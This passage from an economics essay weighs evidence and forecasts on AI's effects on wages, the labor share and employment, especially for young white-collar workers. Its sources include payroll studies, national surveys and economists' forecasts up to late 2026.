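Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether a parent would refuse a sick child better treatment because a machine provided it. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, thinks the person is part of what customers buy in many services. He calls these services the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality, which he says employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. As AI makes other goods cheap, he expects people to spend more of their income on these services, much as cheap food once freed income for other things.

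Part of Imas's evidence is that rich households already spend disproportionately on categories such as dining out, entertainment and education. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent but that of an AI-generated print by only 21 percent. Imas claims only that the labor share will not fall to zero, not that it will hold up.

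The economist Philip Trammell objects that comparing rich and poor households at one time is a bad guide to the future. He told Patel to imagine a Mongolian economist centuries ago who assumed that the available goods would never change. That economist might have predicted that people would eventually have enough yurts, yogurt and horses, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people got richer and invented many new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. AI could invent new products even faster.

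Trammell's example is a good reason not to extrapolate from what the rich buy today, although singers are a small part of the sector Imas describes. Imas told Patel that nobody has collected evidence on how much more people would pay to keep a human in each service when a machine could provide it equally well.

### A smaller share and higher wages

Autor and Kausik (2026) show in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a falling labor share need not lower wages. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labor share. If each worker produces $100 and the labor share is 60 percent, the average wage is $60. If automation raises output per worker to $130 and cuts the labor share to 50 percent, the average wage rises to $65.

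They prove that, in a competitive economy, the labor share that gives the highest average wage depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries. For the United States, they find that a 1 percent fall in the labor share raises the average wage by 2.4 percent, so a drop from 60 to 59 percent of income would raise the average wage by about 4 percent. They attribute roughly 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

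The result concerns the average wage, so many workers could lose out even as it rises. The result also assumes competition. If labor's share falls because powerful firms raise prices or hold down pay, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too. Their American data end in 2019 and the rest by 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

The estimate also cannot hold as labor's share of income falls to zero. With a fixed amount of capital per worker, a labor share of zero means a wage of zero, so beyond some point automation must reduce pay. In Restrepo's model, wages stay above zero as labor's share approaches zero only because compute per worker grows without limit. Autor and Kausik therefore give a reason to expect gains from somewhat more automation, but not from automating everything.

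### Low pay and joblessness

None of these models predicts mass unemployment. They all assume that wages adjust until employers want to hire everyone who offers to work, so when machines become cheaper, pay falls and people keep their jobs. In practice, low pay can lead to joblessness for several reasons.

One is a wage floor, set by law or by a union agreement. If 1 unit of compute can replace a worker whose labor is worth $2, and the minimum wage is $10, an employer would lose $8 by hiring the worker and will buy the compute instead. Without a floor, the worker may still refuse the job, because $2 might not cover bus fare or childcare. Official statistics don't count people who stop looking for work as unemployed, so their joblessness would appear as a fall in the share of people with jobs.

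Employing a worker may also cost a firm more than the wage. Patel and Trammell suggest that firms will design production around AI systems that work much faster than people. The O-ring argument would then count against human workers, because a person doing one step could delay the others or spoil the result, and a firm might turn down someone who offered to work for free.

People may also refuse low-paid work because they can afford to. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that wages could collapse while most people become far better off, because people also receive income from sources such as investments. They published the essay through Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in automation. Their conclusion depends on who owns the machines or receives a share of the profits. Someone with neither investments nor government support would have to live on the $2.

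## Employment data and economists' forecasts since ChatGPT

The US unemployment rate fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). However, the rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Over the same year, labor force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, fell from 62.5 to 61.8 percent, and employment fell slightly. If participation had stayed at 62.5 percent with the same number of jobs, unemployment would have been about 5.1 percent. An aging population also lowers participation, so the drop does not point to AI in particular.

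Payrolls grew by an average of only 67,000 a month over the year to October 2026, then fell by 6,000 in November. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year and thinks the AI layoffs some people predicted for 2026 are merely delayed. In such a market, AI could make it much harder to find a first job while barely changing the national unemployment rate.

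### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this kind of change in the records of ADP, the largest US payroll company. Their sample had 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25, enough to compare young people in different occupations month by month. The government's monthly household survey reaches about 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages.

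The three economists sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models and followed employment in each group from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the first version of the study, from August 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to the least exposed. That estimate controlled for firm-wide shocks, so a company that cut hiring equally in every occupation would not have contributed to it. With data through September 2025, the relative decline was 16 percent.

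The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026) puts the gap at 19 percent as of June 2026. This is a simpler measure that does not adjust for firms, so the three figures do not form a series. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 jobs each category had at the start, it therefore had 89 and 110 respectively at the end, and 89 is 19 percent less than 110. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

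Older workers in exposed occupations did not fall behind as young workers did, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. The gap among the young came from hiring, because their rate of leaving or losing jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay followed similar trends in exposed and other occupations, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid work.

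Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but showed no similar pattern in the second. They suggest that AI replaces knowledge that can be written down and taught, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and complements knowledge gained through experience. This is close to Polanyi's paradox, except that the division here is between junior and senior workers in the same occupation.

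### Rival explanations

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Remote work may also have made firms less willing to train beginners, and school closures may have left graduates less prepared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and then adjusting for other differences between them. The ranges below are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

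| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap on this test, and leaving out computer occupations or technology firms makes little difference. Education explains about half, and the remaining gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero. It is unclear which estimate better measures AI's effect. If the pandemic damaged graduates' skills, the smaller one does. But if AI is best at what colleges teach, education is part of how AI affects employment, and controlling for it removes some of the effect the study is meant to measure.

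The decline also began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The pandemic boom had fully reversed by November 2022, and the remaining 17 points of decline came afterward.

ADP's clients may also be unrepresentative of the whole country. They are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most in education, health and public administration. Young people ADP's clients did not hire may have found similar work at firms outside the sample.

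Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the revision, adds that the estimates adjusted for firms' overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. The study is good evidence that beginners are having a harder time in AI-exposed white-collar work, at least at ADP's clients, but weaker evidence about how much of this is due to AI.

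### What the national surveys can detect

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, measured how workers were spread across occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations should have fallen. The researchers instead found a largely stable labor market, as they explained in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The October 14, 2026 edition of the analysis again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

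This is compatible with the payroll study, which also found no widespread displacement. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11 percent fall in employment among those exposed workers amounts to less than 0.7 percent of all jobs in the sample. The occupational mix would also not reflect some of the change, because if a firm hires an experienced programmer instead of a beginner, the share of workers who are programmers stays the same. Yale's method is suited to finding a large shift between occupations, and there has not been one.

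Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's household survey and found that recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment. The survey could still miss a moderate decline, because it includes few recent graduates and counts a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café as employed.

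*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. That estimate assumes the old trend would have continued, but the report also finds that white-collar employment has actually fallen, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Its researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may be partly responsible.

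These studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, but they do not settle whether AI has hurt young workers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of recent studies, finds that the evidence is inconclusive and that it is too early to conclude that AI has harmed particular groups.

### Losing tasks without losing jobs

One reason for the small overall effect may be that AI takes over tasks faster than jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in November 2026, uses radiologists as its main example. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, and radiologists are in short supply. Besides finding abnormalities, they check a patient's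 history, decide how urgent a case is, explain the results and sign the report.

The article draws on *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who examine when a firm can separate a task from the rest of a job. According to notes from a talk Garicano gave at Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, tasks may need to stay with one person because they require close coordination, because doing one teaches something useful for another, or because someone must answer for a result that can't be divided. Where none of these applies and the work is easy to check, Garicano expects the price of a task to collapse once AI can do it, unless demand grows, regulation protects the worker or customers want a human.

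The radiology example has some of the same weaknesses as the bank teller example. An aging population needs more scans, so AI doesn't account for all of the demand for radiologists. Garicano's argument explains why a firm may not hand over one task at a time, but a firm could still hand over the whole bundle of tasks to an AI system that can do all of them.

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017, applied the distinction to his own career in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026). He thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did. As a junior staff member in the 1990s, he mostly analyzed data and wrote memos, and he believes AI could do 95 percent of that work under the direction of senior economists. He thinks AI could not have replaced him as chair, because he spent his time briefing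 the president, testifying to Congress and persuading people.

Furman's estimate would mean 25 fewer jobs only if the council did no more work than before, which is the kind of assumption economists call the lump of labor fallacy. He recognizes this, and treats what the council should do in future as a separate and more important question. EconoTimes reports that Casey Mulligan, another former economist at the council, has said that AI tools he built in two federal offices increased the demand for economists. But if offices stop hiring juniors, they may later lack people experienced enough for senior work. Furman mainly objects to colleagues who deny the risk, because he thinks their denial hinders preparation for it.

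### Forecasts

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that within five years AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs and unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent, according to Chicago Booth Review. With today's labor force, that would be 17 to 34 million unemployed people, compared with 6.9 million in November 2026. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not see a significant effect of AI on the US labor market. The forecast runs until May 2030, so McCrory's observation does not refute it, despite the headline, but nearly all of the predicted rise would have to happen in the remaining years.

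Economists expected much less disruption when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed them between October 2025 and February 2026. The institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes answers from 69 economists, AI experts, people with strong forecasting records and members of the public. On average, the economists put the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 at 14 percent. In that scenario, AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

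Even in that case, the median economist expected unemployment of only 6 percent. Economists expected a larger change in labor force participation, from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. These figures imply that about 52 of every 100 adults would have jobs in 2050, compared with about 60 in 2025. The economists attributed roughly half of the fall in participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. They also expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 75 percent of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80 percent in 2050. Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) account of the survey puts that share at 71.2 percent in 2025. The labor share could move differently from the concentration of wealth.

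The economists were far from certain, with an 80 percent range of 45.5 to 61 percent for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid AI progress. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the research paper on the survey, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that most of the disagreement among experts was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less was about how fast AI would improve. Two economists could thus agree that such systems would arrive by 2030 and still give very different forecasts for jobs.

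Those who expected modest effects cited the decades firms took to make good use of electricity and computers, as well as shortages of energy and chips. These are reasons to expect slow change, but they give little indication of its eventual effects. The survey also closed in February 2026, before most of that year's advances in AI.

By April, news reports described economists as taking the threat to jobs more seriously. In May, however, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, published an essay making the old argument that such fears rest on the lump of labor fallacy. The firm's financial interest does not make the argument wrong, but a forecast like Amodei's does not have to assume a fixed amount of work, because people could lose jobs faster than they found new ones even while output grew.

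In June The Wall Street Journal published an exchange among Anton Korinek, David Autor and Martha Gimbel, a researcher on the Yale study. Their research can be reconciled because it covers different stages of automation. Gimbel's data describe the labor market so far, Autor's result on wages and the labor share concerns somewhat more automation than today, and Korinek's models, in which wages can rise for a long time before they collapse, concern the approach to full automation. A calm labor market in 2026 is consistent with all three, so it does not show which will matter most in 2036.

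In July, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in a call to prepare for AI's economic effects, under the heading "We Must Act Now", according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Economists disagree on how to prepare. In the institute's survey, 71.8 percent favored retraining, though they expected it to raise participation by only one percentage point under rapid progress. Only 13.7 percent favored a job guarantee, compared with 57.1 percent of the public. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants the government to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, with the aim of full employment. He prefers this to relying on cash payments because workers can demand better pay when employers compete for them.

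### Shorter hours

The economists Alex Tabarrok and Dean Baker argue that if AI reduces the amount of work people do, the reduction could come as shorter hours instead of unemployment. They start from a fall in the total hours employers want and ask how people might share it, whereas the campaigners of the 1890s hoped a shorter day would create jobs.

The average private-sector employee worked 34.4 hours a week in November 2026, according to the latest employment figures. If unemployment rose from 4 to 10 percent, with the same labor force and working week, total hours would fall by about 6 percent. Employers could make the same reduction without dismissing anyone by cutting the average week by about two hours. For 20 percent unemployment, Amodei's worst case, the equivalent cut would be less than six hours per worker, which is close to a four-day week.

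However, nothing in the labor market ensures that lost hours are split evenly. Some costs of employing a person, such as training and health insurance, do not shrink with hours, so an employer who needs 6 percent less labor will often prefer to employ fewer people than to shorten everyone's week. The lost hours may also be in customer service while hospitals are short of nurses, and customer service agents cannot simply take nursing shifts. In the ADP data, employers adjusted by hiring fewer beginners, so the loss fell on people who were not hired instead of being shared with existing employees.

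Income is a harder problem because workers would need hourly pay to rise by about 7 percent in the milder case, and 20 percent in the more severe one, to earn the same amount in a shorter week. AI might make them productive enough for employers to pay that. But if employers want fewer hours because machines do the work more cheaply, hourly pay may fall, and people with no other income would then want to work longer. People who own shares in the machines could afford the extra free time, but in the economists' forecast for rapid progress, nine-tenths of Americans would hold only a fifth of the country's wealth by 2050.
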